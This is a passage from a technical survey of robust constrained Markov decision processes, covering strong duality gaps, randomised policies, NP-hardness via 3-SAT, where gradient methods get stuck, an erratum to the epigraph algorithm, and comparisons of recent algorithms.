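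The robust problem then has the same values as an ordinary constrained one with γ(1 − β) in place of γ. For example, with γ = 0.95 and β of about 0.05, the discount factor falls to 0.90, which halves the expected length of the process from 20 steps to 10. This wouldn't work if the capped cost stopped accumulating when the process failed, because failure would then be the worst outcome for the reward but the best for the cost.

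### Why the best action depends on where the plan starts

With a known transition kernel and a fixed Lagrange multiplier on the cost, one policy is best from every state. This no longer holds when the reward and the cost have different worst-case kernels.

Suppose the planner in the one-step example can choose, after landing in the valuable state, either to work, which earns 10 and costs 1, or to idle, which earns and costs nothing. The price is 9, and there is no discounting. Once the system is in that state, working scores 10 − 9 = 1 and idling scores 0, so the planner should work. One step earlier, a plan to work has a worst-case reward of 2 and a worst-case cost of 0.6, so it scores 2 − 9 × 0.6 = −3.4. A plan to idle still scores 0, so at that point the planner should plan to idle.

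For any single value of q, working would be better from both places. The conflict arises because the uncertain step comes before the choice. The planner judges the reward as if the system will rarely reach the valuable state, but judges the cost as if it often will.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no update can fix this in general. They show that no operator can at once shrink errors by a factor of γ, have each policy's combined score as its fixed point, and let the planner choose each state's action from the current table of scores.

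The same example shows why when the price is raised to 10. Working and idling now both score 0 in the valuable state, so the two plans have the same scores at every possible next state. But at the start, the plan to work scores 2 − 6 = −4 and the plan to idle scores 0. The two tables differ only in their entry for the start, where both plans take the same action. An update that works from the table would have to leave both tables unchanged, because each is correct for its plan. No such update can be a contraction, because a contraction would bring the two tables closer together.

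Evaluating a policy is still easy when the uncertainty set is rectangular. The planner can keep one table for the reward and one for each cost, and run an ordinary worst-case evaluation on each. But it is difficult to use these tables to choose a better policy.

### Does strong duality survive?

As in an ordinary constrained MDP, the best score at any price is an upper bound on the best guaranteed return. The question is whether the lowest such bound equals that return. (Grand-Clément uses "strong duality" for a different equality, in which it makes no difference whether the planner or nature chooses first. Grand-Clément's equality has no prices in it, and it can hold for the reward and for each cost while the equality discussed here fails.)

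In 2022, Wang and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that strong duality holds for robust constrained MDPs. The usual proof for constrained MDPs averages the occupation measures of two policies and relies on the average being the occupation measure of some stationary policy. Wang and colleagues constructed a robust MDP in which the set of occupation measures isn't convex when each policy's measure is computed under its own worst-case kernel, so the average of two measures may not belong to any policy. This rules out the usual proof, but strong duality could still have held for some other reason.

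*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* settled the question for stationary policies in 2025 with a two-state counterexample. An agent starts at home and receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. At home, it can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave succeeds with a probability u between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step away, it always returns home. The discount factor is 0.5, and the expected discounted number of steps away must be at least some threshold.

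The discounted steps always total 2, so requiring a minimum number of steps away also caps the steps at home, which the example rewards. The reward is lowest when leaving is easy (u = 0.75), and the constraint is hardest to meet when leaving is difficult (u = 0.25).

The paper illustrates the gap with a threshold of 1, which no stationary policy can meet. Even a process that always tries to leave is only guaranteed 2/9 of a step away, so the gap of 21/22 that the paper reports has no meaning. Its formulas do give a genuine gap for thresholds that can be met, such as 1/9. If x is the probability of trying to leave at each step at home, the two worst cases are

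steps at home = 4 / (2 + 0.75x)

steps away = 2x / (8 + x).

To guarantee 1/9 of a step away, x must be at least 8/17, or about 0.471. A higher x only lowers the reward, so the best stationary policy uses x = 8/17 and guarantees 1.7.

Suppose a policy loses λ for each unit by which the steps away fall short of 1/9 and gains λ for each unit of excess. Always staying then scores 2 − λ/9, and always trying to leave scores 16/11 + λ/9. Both equal 19/11, or about 1.727, when λ = 27/11. No stationary policy scores higher at this λ, and no other λ gives a smaller upper bound. The gap is therefore 19/11 − 1.7 = 3/110, or about 0.027.

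In the machine example, every policy had the same score at the optimal price, so the policy that used exactly the permitted cost was among the best. Here, the policies that randomise between staying and leaving score less than either extreme, and the policy with x = 8/17 scores only 1.7. This policy solves the constrained problem, but a planner maximising the score would not choose it, whatever the price.

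The gap is under 2 per cent of the guaranteed return, and we can't tell from one example how large gaps are in practice. The paper also notes that a gap doesn't rule out a primal-dual algorithm finding the best policy. But the algorithm loses the general guarantee that came from strong duality.

### Tossing the coin once closes the gap

Suppose the planner tosses a fair coin at the start and then either always stays or always tries to leave. Always staying gives 2 steps at home and none away, under any kernel. Always trying to leave gives at least 16/11 at home and 2/9 away. The averages are 19/11 and 1/9, so this policy meets the constraint and reaches the dual bound.

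| Policy | Guaranteed steps at home | Guaranteed steps away |
|---|---|---|
| always stay | 2 | 0 |
| always try to leave | 1.455 | 0.222 |
| try with probability 8/17 at each step | 1.700 | 0.111 |
| try with probability 1/2 at each step | 1.684 | 0.118 |
| toss a fair coin once | 1.727 | 0.111 |

In an ordinary constrained MDP, some stationary policy always matches a single coin toss at the start. In the machine example, a probability of 0.480 at each working step matched a probability of 0.519 at the start. The matching probability depends on how often the process visits each state, and therefore on the kernel. Here, a stationary policy would have to try to leave with probability 0.421 if u = 0.75 and 0.471 if u = 0.25, but it can use only one probability. If it uses 0.471 to meet the constraint, it leaves too often when u = 0.75 and leaving is easier.

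The planner can do better still by remembering both the coin toss and whether it has been away. With probability 4/9, it always stays at home. Otherwise, it tries to leave until it has been away once, then stays at home forever. This policy still guarantees 1/9 of a step away, and it raises the guaranteed steps at home to 37/21, or about 1.762. It loses less reward when leaving is easy because it stops trying to leave once it has succeeded. Stationary policies are therefore no longer enough, even with an sa-rectangular set and a single constraint.

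Zhang and colleagues had already used the single draw in 2024 to prove strong duality. Their planner draws a deterministic policy at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. They define the worst-case return of this mixture as the average of the separate policies' worst-case returns, and do the same for the constraints. This makes the problem linear in the probabilities of the draw, so strong duality holds as long as some mixture strictly satisfies every constraint.

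The 2024 proof and the 2025 counterexample therefore don't contradict each other. The 2025 paper objects that the proof redefines the problem, since the usual definition lets the planner choose actions at random at each step. That is accurate, but the usual definition isn't inherently the right one. In ordinary constrained MDPs, the two definitions gave the same expected totals, so nobody had to choose between them.

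The choice matters more in practice, partly because the limit then applies only to the average over episodes. In the example, half of all episodes never spend a step away, and the constraint holds only because the other half make up for them. As with the machines that drew their speed once, this may be fine for a fleet with a shared target, or for one robot that draws again every morning, but it is harder to defend for a single device that draws once and then runs for years.

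Zhang and colleagues' definition can also be too pessimistic, because it lets nature choose a different kernel for each policy in the draw. Suppose a process goes left with probability q, again between 0.2 and 0.6, and otherwise goes right. A fair coin decides between a policy that earns 10 only on the left and one that earns 10 only on the right. Their separate worst-case expected rewards are 2 and 4, which average 3. But if nature has to choose q before the coin is tossed, the expected reward is 5 whatever q is. Strong duality also holds under this milder definition, because the worst-case expected reward is concave in the probabilities of the draw and the worst-case expected cost is convex in them.

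Finally, the planner can't replace the draw with a single policy that averages the action probabilities. Kitamura and colleagues warn against this because returns aren't linear in the policy. In the example, averaging the two policies means trying to leave with probability 1/2 at each step. This meets the constraint but guarantees only 1.684, less than the best stationary policy guarantees. In other problems, the averaged policy could break the limit.

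### Strong duality would not be enough

Even with the right Lagrange multiplier, the planner has to find the policy with the best score. Neither the linear program nor the recursion can do this in general, so researchers have mostly turned to policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps. If the process can start in any state, these methods work for ordinary MDPs and therefore for constrained MDPs with a fixed multiplier.

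Kitamura and colleagues show that gradient methods can fail in the combined problem with as few as two transition kernels. In their example, one kernel is the worst for the objective and the other is the worst for the constraint. At one policy, a small change towards a better action improves the objective under the first kernel but worsens the constraint under the second, and the two effects cancel. In a slightly altered version, every small change worsens the weighted sum of objective and constraint, so the method gets stuck. With γ = 0.9 and discounted costs between 0 and 10, the resulting policy can be about 1.7 worse than the best one. This can happen even when the constraint is weighted by the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

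*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that small steps still lead to the best policy if each policy has a single worst-case kernel, even when there are several possible cost functions. Small steps can fail when a policy has several worst-case kernels and a change that improves the policy under one makes it worse under another. The paper also proves that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP can be NP-hard, so a better search method won't always solve the problem.

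## How hard is it to satisfy constraints in the worst case?

Before looking for a good policy, a planner needs to know whether any policy meets the limits. In an ordinary constrained MDP, the planner can check this with a linear program. With a single limit and an sa-rectangular uncertainty set, the planner can use worst-case value iteration to find the lowest worst-case cost and compare it with the limit. Kitamura and colleagues proved in April 2026 that with many limits, the problem can be NP-hard even if the set is sa-rectangular. Their proof requires uncertainty only about the first transition and doesn't involve the reward.

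### Turning a logic problem into a planning problem

The proof starts from a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about variables that can be true or false. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. It is NP-hard to decide whether any single assignment of truth values satisfies every clause.

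The following formula is small enough to check by hand. Each clause has only two literals, but repeating one of those literals would make three.

1. A or B
2. A or not B
3. not A or B
4. not A or not B

Clauses 1 to 3 are all true only if A and B are both true, but then clause 4 is false. The formula therefore has no solution, though it would have one without clause 4.

Kitamura and colleagues turn such a formula into a process with a start state, a state for each clause and a state for each variable. From the start state, nature can send the process to any clause state. There the planner picks one of the clause's variables, and the process moves to that variable's state and stays there forever. At every step in a variable state, the planner answers "true" or "false". A stationary policy has to treat A the same way whichever clause the process came through, so its answers act like an assignment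 of truth values.

Each clause has its own cost function. For clause 1, answering "false" at A or B costs 1 per step because it doesn't satisfy the clause, and answering "true" costs 1/(2 − γ), or 0.909 when γ = 0.9. The state for clause 1 also costs 0.909, and the other clause states cost nothing. The other cost functions follow the same pattern, and a variable that doesn't appear in a clause costs nothing under that clause's function.

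Every cost has the same limit,

γ / ((2 − γ)(1 − γ)) = 8.18.

This is exactly the cost if the process goes through the clause's state and every later answer satisfies the clause. If every later answer is wrong, the cost is 8.92. The table gives the worst-case costs of three policies, each of which picks a variable that satisfies the clause whenever one exists.

| Answers at A and B | Clause 1 cost | Clause 2 cost | Clause 3 cost | Clause 4 cost |
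|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.92 |
| A true, B false | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.92 | 8.18 |
| a fair coin at every step | 8.55 | 8.55 | 8.55 | 8.55 |

The policy in the top row would be feasible without clause 4, but adding that clause rules out every stationary policy. For any formula, a feasible stationary policy exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so an efficient test for feasibility would also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

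### Why each cost has its own worst-case kernel

The argument works only if nature maximizes the clause 1 cost by sending the process to clause 1, and likewise for the other clauses. Going through clause 1 costs at least 8.18, even if all the answers are right. Going through any other clause state avoids the first charge and costs at most 1 per step from step 2 onwards, which adds up to at most 8.1. The margin is small, but it is positive for every γ below 1, because 1/(2 − γ) is larger than γ.

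To see why the extra charges are needed, suppose that right answers and clause states cost nothing. With A and B both true, the policy satisfies clause 3 through B. But nature could send the process to clause 2, where the policy moves to A and answers "true" forever. That answer is wrong for clause 3, so the clause 3 cost would be 8.1 instead of zero, although the assignment satisfies the clause. With the charges, this path still costs 8.1, but the limit is now higher than that.

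If the planner knew the first transition, this would be an ordinary constrained MDP, which a linear program could solve however many limits it had. The problem is hard because the same stationary policy must meet each limit under a different kernel. Rectangularity doesn't make it easier, since nature already chooses the first transition separately for each action and every other transition is certain. Letting nature randomise between clause states also makes no difference, because the expected cost is linear in those probabilities and the worst case is still a single clause state.

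Rectangularity makes it easy to find the worst case of one total, but not to handle several costs with different worst cases. The regret problem of Engelen and colleagues is hard for a similar reason.

### Is it easier to come close?

It would be reassuring if a planner could at least find a policy that nearly meets the limits. The 3-SAT construction rules this out for small errors. Suppose that the formula has no solution, and take any stationary policy. Replace its answer at each variable by the more likely one. The result is an assignment, so it fails some clause. At every variable in that clause, the policy must answer wrongly at least half the time, so its cost exceeds the limit by at least half the difference between 8.18 and 8.92. In general, the excess is at least

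γ² / (2(2 − γ)),

or about 0.37 at γ = 0.9. If an efficient method always came closer than this whenever a feasible policy existed, it would solve 3-SAT. The construction can't give a higher threshold, because tossing a fair coin at every variable exceeds each limit by exactly this amount, whatever the formula.

The proof uses costs between 0 and 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, the total can be as high as 10, and the threshold is about 4 per cent of that range. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.49 out of 100, or about 0.5 per cent. The proof therefore does not rule out an efficient method with an error of a few per cent of the range when γ is close to 1.

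### Memory, random draws and a single limit

The result applies only to stationary policies. A policy that remembers which clause state it passed through could choose "true" at A after clause 1 and "false" after clause 4. It would meet every limit for every formula, even those with no solution, so all the problems in the proof are easy for a planner with a little memory. The restriction to stationary policies is serious because memory can improve the guarantee in robust constrained problems, as in the earlier example of leaving home.

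Other hardness results cover policies with memory, but for different problems. Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, studied models in which every transition probability lies in an interval. A policy may use the whole history and must meet several requirements, each in its own worst case. They proved that deciding whether such a policy exists is PSPACE-hard, and therefore NP-hard. However, their requirements are undiscounted and can include reaching given states with some minimum probability. A policy may then have to remember which of n goals it has reached, and their method for turning goals into rewards multiplies the number of states by 2ⁿ to keep this record. Discounted cost limits need no such record, so the hardness result may not carry over to them.

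Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) state in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* that finding a robust policy is NP-hard when the uncertainty set isn't rectangular, even if the policy can use the full history and there are no cost limits. Kitamura and colleagues point out that the proof is not publicly available.

Drawing a stationary policy at random at the start and keeping it throughout doesn't make exact feasibility easier here, although it closed the gap between the constrained problem and its dual in the previous section. No policy has a worst-case cost below 8.18 for any clause, so the average over the draw can meet all the limits only if every policy in the draw does. Each of those policies would then give a solution to the formula.

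Coming close to meeting the limits does become easier, though. Suppose the planner draws a random truth value for every variable at the start. A clause with three different variables then fails with probability 1/8, and the average cost exceeds each limit by only 0.09. A planner who may randomise this way and can tolerate an excess of 0.1 will always succeed on these problems, so the threshold of 0.37 doesn't apply to random draws.

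The proof also needs one cost function for each clause of the formula. If the number of limits is fixed at K, the proof covers only formulas with K clauses. A computer can solve those by trying every way of picking one option from each clause, which takes at most 3ᴷ attempts. The result therefore gives no reason to think that problems with two or three limits, probably the ones engineers meet most often, are intractable.

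With one limit, feasibility is easy to check. Finding the best guaranteed return under that limit is a different problem, because the return and the cost can have different worst-case kernels. Nobody appears to have proved this problem hard or found an efficient algorithm for it.

### How gradient descent gets stuck

The policy gradient methods from the previous section usually use projected subgradient descent. At each round, the planner finds a worst-case kernel for the current policy and calculates how the cost under that kernel would change with each action probability. The planner then adjusts the probabilities slightly to lower that cost. If the resulting numbers aren't valid probabilities, the planner replaces them with the nearest valid ones.

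Kitamura and colleagues give an example in which this fails with only two kernels, one cost and no limits. A process moves between two rooms and a toll state, which costs 1 per visit. Under kernel 1, action a always leads to room 1. Action b keeps the process in room 2 if it is already there, but from room 1 it leads to the toll state and then to room 2. Kernel 2 is the same with the rooms swapped. The process starts in each room with probability 0.45 and in the toll state with probability 0.1, and γ = 0.9.

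Always taking action a is optimal. The process incurs a toll only if it starts in the toll state, so the expected cost is 0.1. Always taking action b also leads to a toll from one of the rooms, which raises the expected cost to 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505 under either kernel.

Suppose a planner who always takes action b instead takes action a in room 1 with probability 0.01. Under kernel 1, this lowers the cost by about 0.0004 because it slightly delays the toll. Under kernel 2, the process would otherwise stay in room 1, the safe room, forever. Leaving leads to another toll, so the cost rises by about 0.07. The same change in room 2 has the same effects with the kernels reversed. The policy is therefore a local minimum of the worst-case cost, even though that cost is five times the optimum. The table shows the barrier between this policy and the optimum when the planner uses the same probabilities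 in both rooms.

| Probability of action a | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 0.577 |
| 0.5 | 1.936 |
| 0.9 | 0.810 |
| 1 | 0.100 |

Suppose descent starts from the policy that always takes action b. Both kernels are then tied for worst, and we can suppose the planner uses kernel 1. The first step makes action a slightly more likely in room 1, and kernel 2 becomes the worst. The next step undoes that change and makes action a slightly more likely in room 2. With a small enough step size, this continues forever, and no action probability ever moves by more than three times the step size.

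A better search method can't always avoid this difficulty. Kitamura and colleagues adapt the 3-SAT argument to problems with a finite list of kernels, a single cost and no limits. Each clause has its own kernel, which determines which clause state the process visits and which answers lead to a costly state. At γ = 0.9, it is NP-hard to find a stationary policy within 3.6 of the lowest worst-case cost, on a scale that goes up to 10. Evaluating a policy is still easy, because the planner only has to compute its cost under each kernel on the list.

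With constraints, the objective can conflict with a limit, as in the earlier example from Kitamura and colleagues' epigraph paper. In the version where the gradients cancel exactly, with γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1 on the constraint cost, the method can stop at a policy with worst-case costs of 9.75 for the objective and 9.5 for the constraint. Another policy has worst-case costs of 7.25 and 9.75, so its total is 2.25 lower.

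### The epigraph algorithm and its erratum

The same paper, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, proposed using the "epigraph form" of the problem to avoid adding conflicting gradients. This form turns the objective into one more limit. The description of the algorithm below uses a reward in place of the paper's objective cost.

1. Set a target for the guaranteed return, halfway between the highest and lowest values still in question.
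2. Look for a policy whose largest violation is as small as possible. The violations are the amount by which the guaranteed return falls short of the target and the amounts by which the worst-case costs exceed their limits.
3. If the largest violation is zero or less, the target is achievable, so continue with higher targets. Otherwise continue with lower ones.

In the earlier example of leaving home, the best guaranteed return for a stationary policy was 1.7. Starting with a range from 0 to 2, the planner would succeed at 1 and 1.5, fail at 1.75, succeed at 1.625 and 1.6875, and continue towards 1.7. Lagrange multipliers gave only an upper bound of 1.727 there, but the epigraph form needs neither multipliers nor strong duality.

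Step 2 uses subgradient descent. In each round, the planner finds the largest violation and its worst-case kernel, then changes the policy to reduce that violation alone. Kitamura and colleagues claimed that this always leads to the smallest possible violation if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The whole algorithm would then find an ε-optimal policy after a number of worst-case policy evaluations that grows as 1/ε⁴. They called it the first algorithm with such a guarantee for robust constrained MDPs. It could still be slow, because for a finite list of kernels the bound on the number of operations includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)¹⁴.

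To prove the claim, Kitamura and colleagues had to show that descent can't stop at a poor policy. This is difficult when several violations or kernels tie for the worst. Each has its own gradient, and descent can stall when some weighted average of these gradients leaves no direction of improvement. They first considered the gradients one at a time, then used a minimax theorem to argue that allowing averages makes no difference, but the theorem doesn't justify this step.

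For a counterexample, let y be −1 or 1, and let x be any number from −1 to 1. For either y, setting x = y makes the product xy equal 1. If averages of −1 and 1 are also allowed, y can be 0, and then xy is 0 for every x. Similarly, two opposite gradients each leave room for improvement, but their average is zero. Working on only the largest violation therefore doesn't prevent conflicts. When two violations are tied, descent can alternate between them, as it does between the kernels in the two-room example.

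The faulty argument was meant to repair an earlier one. In 2023, Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik claimed that descent finds the best policy in robust MDPs without constraints, for very general uncertainty sets. Kitamura and colleagues noticed that part of the proof of this claim bounds a positive number by a negative one, and they offered what they called a more rigorous version. The example with two rooms shows that the claim itself is false.

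Kitamura and colleagues have since added an erratum to the first page of the epigraph paper. They identify the false equation, give the counterexample with −1 and 1, and acknowledge that the paper's main result is wrong. Toshinori Kitamura is the first author of both that paper and the 2026 paper that refutes it.

Rewriting the problem in terms of targets is still valid, and so is the search over targets if some other method can solve step 2. If descent gets stuck in step 2, the planner may wrongly reject an achievable target. It may then end up with a worse policy than necessary, or with one that breaks the limits even though a feasible policy exists. When worst-case costs are easy to compute, as they are for common sa-rectangular sets, the planner can check whether the final policy is feasible, but a failed search doesn't show that no feasible policy exists.

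The error doesn't affect the paper's experiments, though they were small. One set used random problems with seven states, four actions, five possible kernels and five constraints. Another used five states, three actions and an uncertainty set based on relative entropy. In averages over ten runs, the epigraph algorithm quickly found feasible policies with low objective costs in both settings, while the Lagrangian methods sometimes found no feasible policy. On ordinary constrained MDPs, the epigraph algorithm came close to the optimum from linear programming. NP-hardness concerns the hardest problems, so good results on random ones don't contradict it.

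### When descent does work

The 2026 paper also gives two conditions, either of which is enough for subgradient descent to find an ε-optimal policy, again if the process can start in any state.

One condition is that every policy has a single worst-case kernel. An ordinary constrained MDP meets this condition because it has only one kernel, so the epigraph approach is still justified there. The planner can also make the worst case unique by penalising nature for moving away from the nominal model. A large enough quadratic penalty achieves this for any convex uncertainty set, rectangular or not, but it changes the planner's problem.

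A robust constrained MDP can have more than one worst-case kernel even when each cost has only one. This happens when two costs exceed their limits by the same amount but have different worst-case kernels. In the small 3-SAT example, all four costs are tied when the planner tosses fair coins. This problem doesn't arise for the machine with a repair limit, because its return and its repair cost share a worst-case kernel.

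The other condition allows several worst-case kernels, as long as one of them gives an expected cost at least as high as the others do for every state and action. This is the expected cost of taking the action once and following the current policy afterwards. Any action that improves on the policy under that kernel therefore improves on it under all the worst-case kernels, so the gradients can't conflict. Robust MDPs with a single cost and an sa-rectangular set meet this condition. Kitamura and colleagues show that r-rectangular sets do too, with costs that depend only on the state and action.

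Under either condition, the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε for an ordinary MDP. The bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸, or 10¹⁸ for γ = 0.9, so it is useful mainly as proof that descent eventually succeeds. Kitamura and colleagues don't know whether the 1/ε⁴ rate can be improved.

Neither condition covers s-rectangular sets in general. Worst-case value iteration solves those problems when there are no cost limits and the set is convex, but it is not known whether descent does too. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that it does. They give an s-rectangular example in which one action keeps the process in a state with no cost, the other sends it to a state that costs 1 at every step forever, and nature chooses which action has which effect. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case cost is 9 if the planner always takes the same action, and it falls steadily to 8.18 as the probability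 of each action approaches 1/2. When the probabilities are equal, the two kernels give the same cost but a different action is better under each, so both conditions fail. However, descent cannot get stuck at any other policy.

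## Which algorithms handle constraints and model error together, and what do they guarantee?

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a near-optimal stationary policy for every robust constrained MDP. Each algorithm in this section therefore either guarantees less than a near-optimal policy or assumes conditions that the hard cases violate. Most also assume that the planner can compute any policy's worst-case return and costs, which is reasonable for common rectangular uncertainty sets.

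### The first attempts

Wang and colleagues describe two methods from 2020, one by Russel, Benosman and Van Baar and one by Mankowitz and colleagues for continuous control. Both compute a policy's worst-case values and then improve the policy with a standard method that ignores uncertainty. Russel and colleagues, for instance, put the worst-case values into the ordinary policy gradient formula. Wang and colleagues object that the worst-case kernel changes with the policy, so the result is not the gradient of the worst-case return. Even when that kernel is unique, a correct gradient must use both the values and the visit frequencies under that kernel. A step along the wrong gradient can make the policy worse, and neither method had a convergence guarantee.

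### Robust primal-dual updates

Wang and colleagues' own method uses the true gradients. Write R(π) for the guaranteed return, C(π) for the worst-case cost and d for its limit. Each round makes two changes:

- λ becomes λ + η [C(π) − d − ωλ], kept between 0 and a cap Λ
- the policy's parameters move in the direction ∇R(π) − λ∇C(π).

η is a step size, and ω is a small number that shrinks over time and keeps the multiplier stable. The two gradients come from different worst-case kernels, so the method avoids the mistake of giving the combined reward r − λc to a robust solver.

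The method requires smoothly changing gradients and the existence of a policy that meets the limit with room to spare. The size of that margin determines the cap on λ. Within about 1/ε⁴ rounds, the method passes through a point where both updates are nearly zero. The policy there exceeds the limit by at most 2ε, provided that λ is not at its cap. The paper describes this as always returning a feasible policy, but if the method fails to find one, the excess cost keeps raising λ until it reaches the cap, where the bound no longer applies.

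This doesn't conflict with NP-hardness because a policy that small changes cannot improve may still be poor. In Kitamura and colleagues' earlier example, a gradient method stopped at a policy whose total cost was 2.25 higher than another policy's.

The smoothness assumption also fails for contamination sets, where the worst case includes the lowest state value and the lowest state can change abruptly. Wang and colleagues replace the minimum with

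−(1/σ) log Σ exp(−σ v(s)),

which approaches it as σ grows. For states worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, this gives 0.56 at σ = 1 and 0.999 at σ = 5. They also give a version that learns from samples. It needs values accurate to about ε² in each of 1/ε⁴ rounds. With the sampling rate they cite, that comes to roughly 1/ε⁸ samples, so halving ε takes 256 times as many.

They tested the new method on randomly generated MDPs, an 8 × 8 frozen lake with holes, and a taxi that picks up and drops off passengers on a 5 × 5 map. Model error could redirect 20 or 30 per cent of the transition probability. An ordinary primal-dual method earned more reward but broke the worst-case constraint. A method built on the 2020 approach met the constraint but earned less than the new method, which also met it. The constrained quantities were mostly random numbers, so they had little to do with safety.

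### Improving one quantity at a time

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* presents an algorithm that uses no Lagrange multipliers. The algorithm keeps a target for the guaranteed return and checks whether the current policy meets the target and every limit, within a tolerance δ.

1. If some limit is broken by more than δ, take a step that lowers that cost.
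2. If the limits hold but the return is more than δ below the target, take a step that raises the return.
3. If everything passes, save the policy and set the target to its return.

As printed, the third rule changes the target but not the policy, so once a policy passes, the algorithm would never change it. In a working version, the third rule presumably also updates the policy to raise the return.

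Each step is a natural policy gradient step. To raise the return, it multiplies the probability of action a in state s by a factor proportional to

exp( η Q(s, a) / (1 − γ) ),

where Q(s, a) is the worst-case return from taking a once and then following the current policy. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. To lower a cost, the method uses the cost's worst-case value with a minus sign.

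The proof assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some fixed frequency under its worst-case kernel. After T rounds, the loss of return and the constraint violation are each at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as 1/√T, and the second is proportional to c and doesn't shrink with more rounds. Here c is the largest total variation distance between two kernels' next-state distributions for the same state and action.

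An earlier version of the paper claimed convergence without the c term. Public comments during review showed that the proof mishandled negative values of the advantage (the difference between an action's value and the policy's average). The paper thanks Arnob Ghosh and Toshinori Kitamura, who both work on competing methods, for comments that helped correct an error.

The corrected guarantee is weak because a planner who ignores the uncertainty gets one of the same form. Suppose rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so totals can reach 10. Changing every next-state distribution by at most c changes a policy's total by at most 90c. A planner who solved the nominal problem by linear programming would therefore lose at most 90c in guaranteed return and exceed each limit by at most 90c. The paper acknowledges that a method for ordinary constrained MDPs should have the same kind of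 bound. In the 3-SAT construction, the first transition can lead to any clause state, so c is 1 and the guarantee is not useful.

The experiments are more encouraging. In a 4 × 6 grid, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a target, loses 1 for landing on a forbidden block, and loses 0.1 for every other step. Hitting a block or leaving the grid also adds 1 to the total cost, which must stay below 0.2 in expectation. Moves always succeed in training but can slip in the test. The robust method learned the longer, safer route, while its non-robust counterpart, CRPO, learned the shortest one, which risks exceeding the cost limit when moves slip.

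In the second test, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill and incurs a cost of 1 whenever its speed exceeds 0.06. Both methods learned to reach the goal under the normal gravity of 0.0025, but the robust one had a much lower cost when gravity was raised to 0.003. These two comparisons show the benefit of robustness more than that of this particular update rule.

A third experiment used a simulated running robot with a limit on energy use, and it included robust baselines. A robust policy gradient method without constraints made the robot run fastest but exceeded the energy limit. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, the rectified method scored higher than a robust primal-dual one.

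### One function for the return and the limits

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, combine the return and the limits into one function. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and let L(π) be the difference between the highest conceivable return, 1/(1 − γ), and the policy's guaranteed return. Their method minimises

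max { L(π)/λ, C₁(π) − d₁, …, C_K(π) − d_K }.

If λ is large, any sizeable constraint violation is the largest term, so the method reduces it first. When no violation is the largest term, the method raises the return. Each update is a natural policy gradient step under the worst-case kernel for the largest term, and the output is the best policy found. Unlike the epigraph method, it doesn't need to search over targets for the return.

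The policy at the minimum can exceed a limit by at most 1/(λ(1 − γ)). For the machine with a known kernel, a repair limit of 1.5 and λ = 50, the best policy from Working runs fast with probability 0.517 and has a repair cost of 1.547. Its return is 76.36, while the best policy that respects the limit has a return of 76.17.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that if the optimal policy stays below every limit by a known margin, the method returns a policy that breaks no limit and is within ε of the best return after about 1/ε² rounds. They also prove a guarantee that doesn't require this margin, but the policy may then exceed the limits by ε and the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁴.

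The margin requirement is much stronger than the usual requirement that some policy has room to spare. Suppose the uncertainty set is rectangular and the process can start in any state. If a policy isn't optimal for the problem without limits, shifting it slightly towards actions with better worst-case values raises its guaranteed return. If that policy also has a margin under every limit, a small enough shift keeps it feasible, so it can't be the best feasible policy. The first result therefore covers only problems in which the limits don't lower the best guaranteed return. With a known kernel, the machine meets this requirement only if its repair limit is above 2.13, where the operator would always run fast anyway.

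Both results also need two assumptions. The first is that no kernel in the set gives a next state more than β/γ times its nominal probability, for some β below 1. A nominal breakdown probability of 0.3 could rise to at most 0.333 at γ = 0.9, and to at most 0.303 at γ = 0.99. The bound on the number of rounds contains a factor of 1/(1 − β)², so it becomes very large as the allowed probabilities approach these limits.

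The second assumption is that one policy minimises the combined function from every starting state. Constrained problems generally have no such policy, and the machine example has none even when the kernel is known. The best policy starting from Working runs the machine fast with probability 0.517. Starting from Repair, even always running slow exceeds the limit by 0.24, so the best policy always runs slow.

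This assumption also excludes hard 3-SAT cases. In the earlier formula without its fourth clause, the only feasible policy from the usual start always answers "true" at variable A. If the process began in A's own state, that policy would have a worst-case cost of 10, while tossing a fair coin at A would lower it to 9.55, so no policy is best from both starting points. If the result held without these assumptions, the method would solve 3-SAT efficiently.

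The proof appears to need an even stronger assumption than the one it makes. One step requires the best policy to do at least as well as the current one, from every state, on the particular cost or loss that the method is reducing. The assumption only guarantees that the best policy has the lower maximum over all the terms. It can still have a higher value for one of them, so this step doesn't follow.

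In all their experiments, Ganguly and colleagues set λ to 50, assumed no margin, and didn't enforce the limit on β. They used uncertainty sets based on relative entropy. One environment was a river with six islands, where a swimmer earns rewards only at the two ends and the danger increases downstream. Only their method found a feasible policy there. A variant that used squared distances in its policy updates came closer to feasibility than the epigraph method but sometimes violated the constraint. On a random problem with 15 states and 20 actions, their method found a feasible policy and earned more than either alternative.

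It was also faster. The table gives average running times in seconds on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

| Environment | New method | Epigraph, γ = 0.9 | Epigraph, γ = 0.99 | Epigraph, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 49 | 191 | 229 | 290 |
| random problem | 78 | 290 | 316 | 453 |
| frozen lake | 160 | 454 | 561 | 620 |
| garbage collection | 177 | 345 | 400 | 490 |

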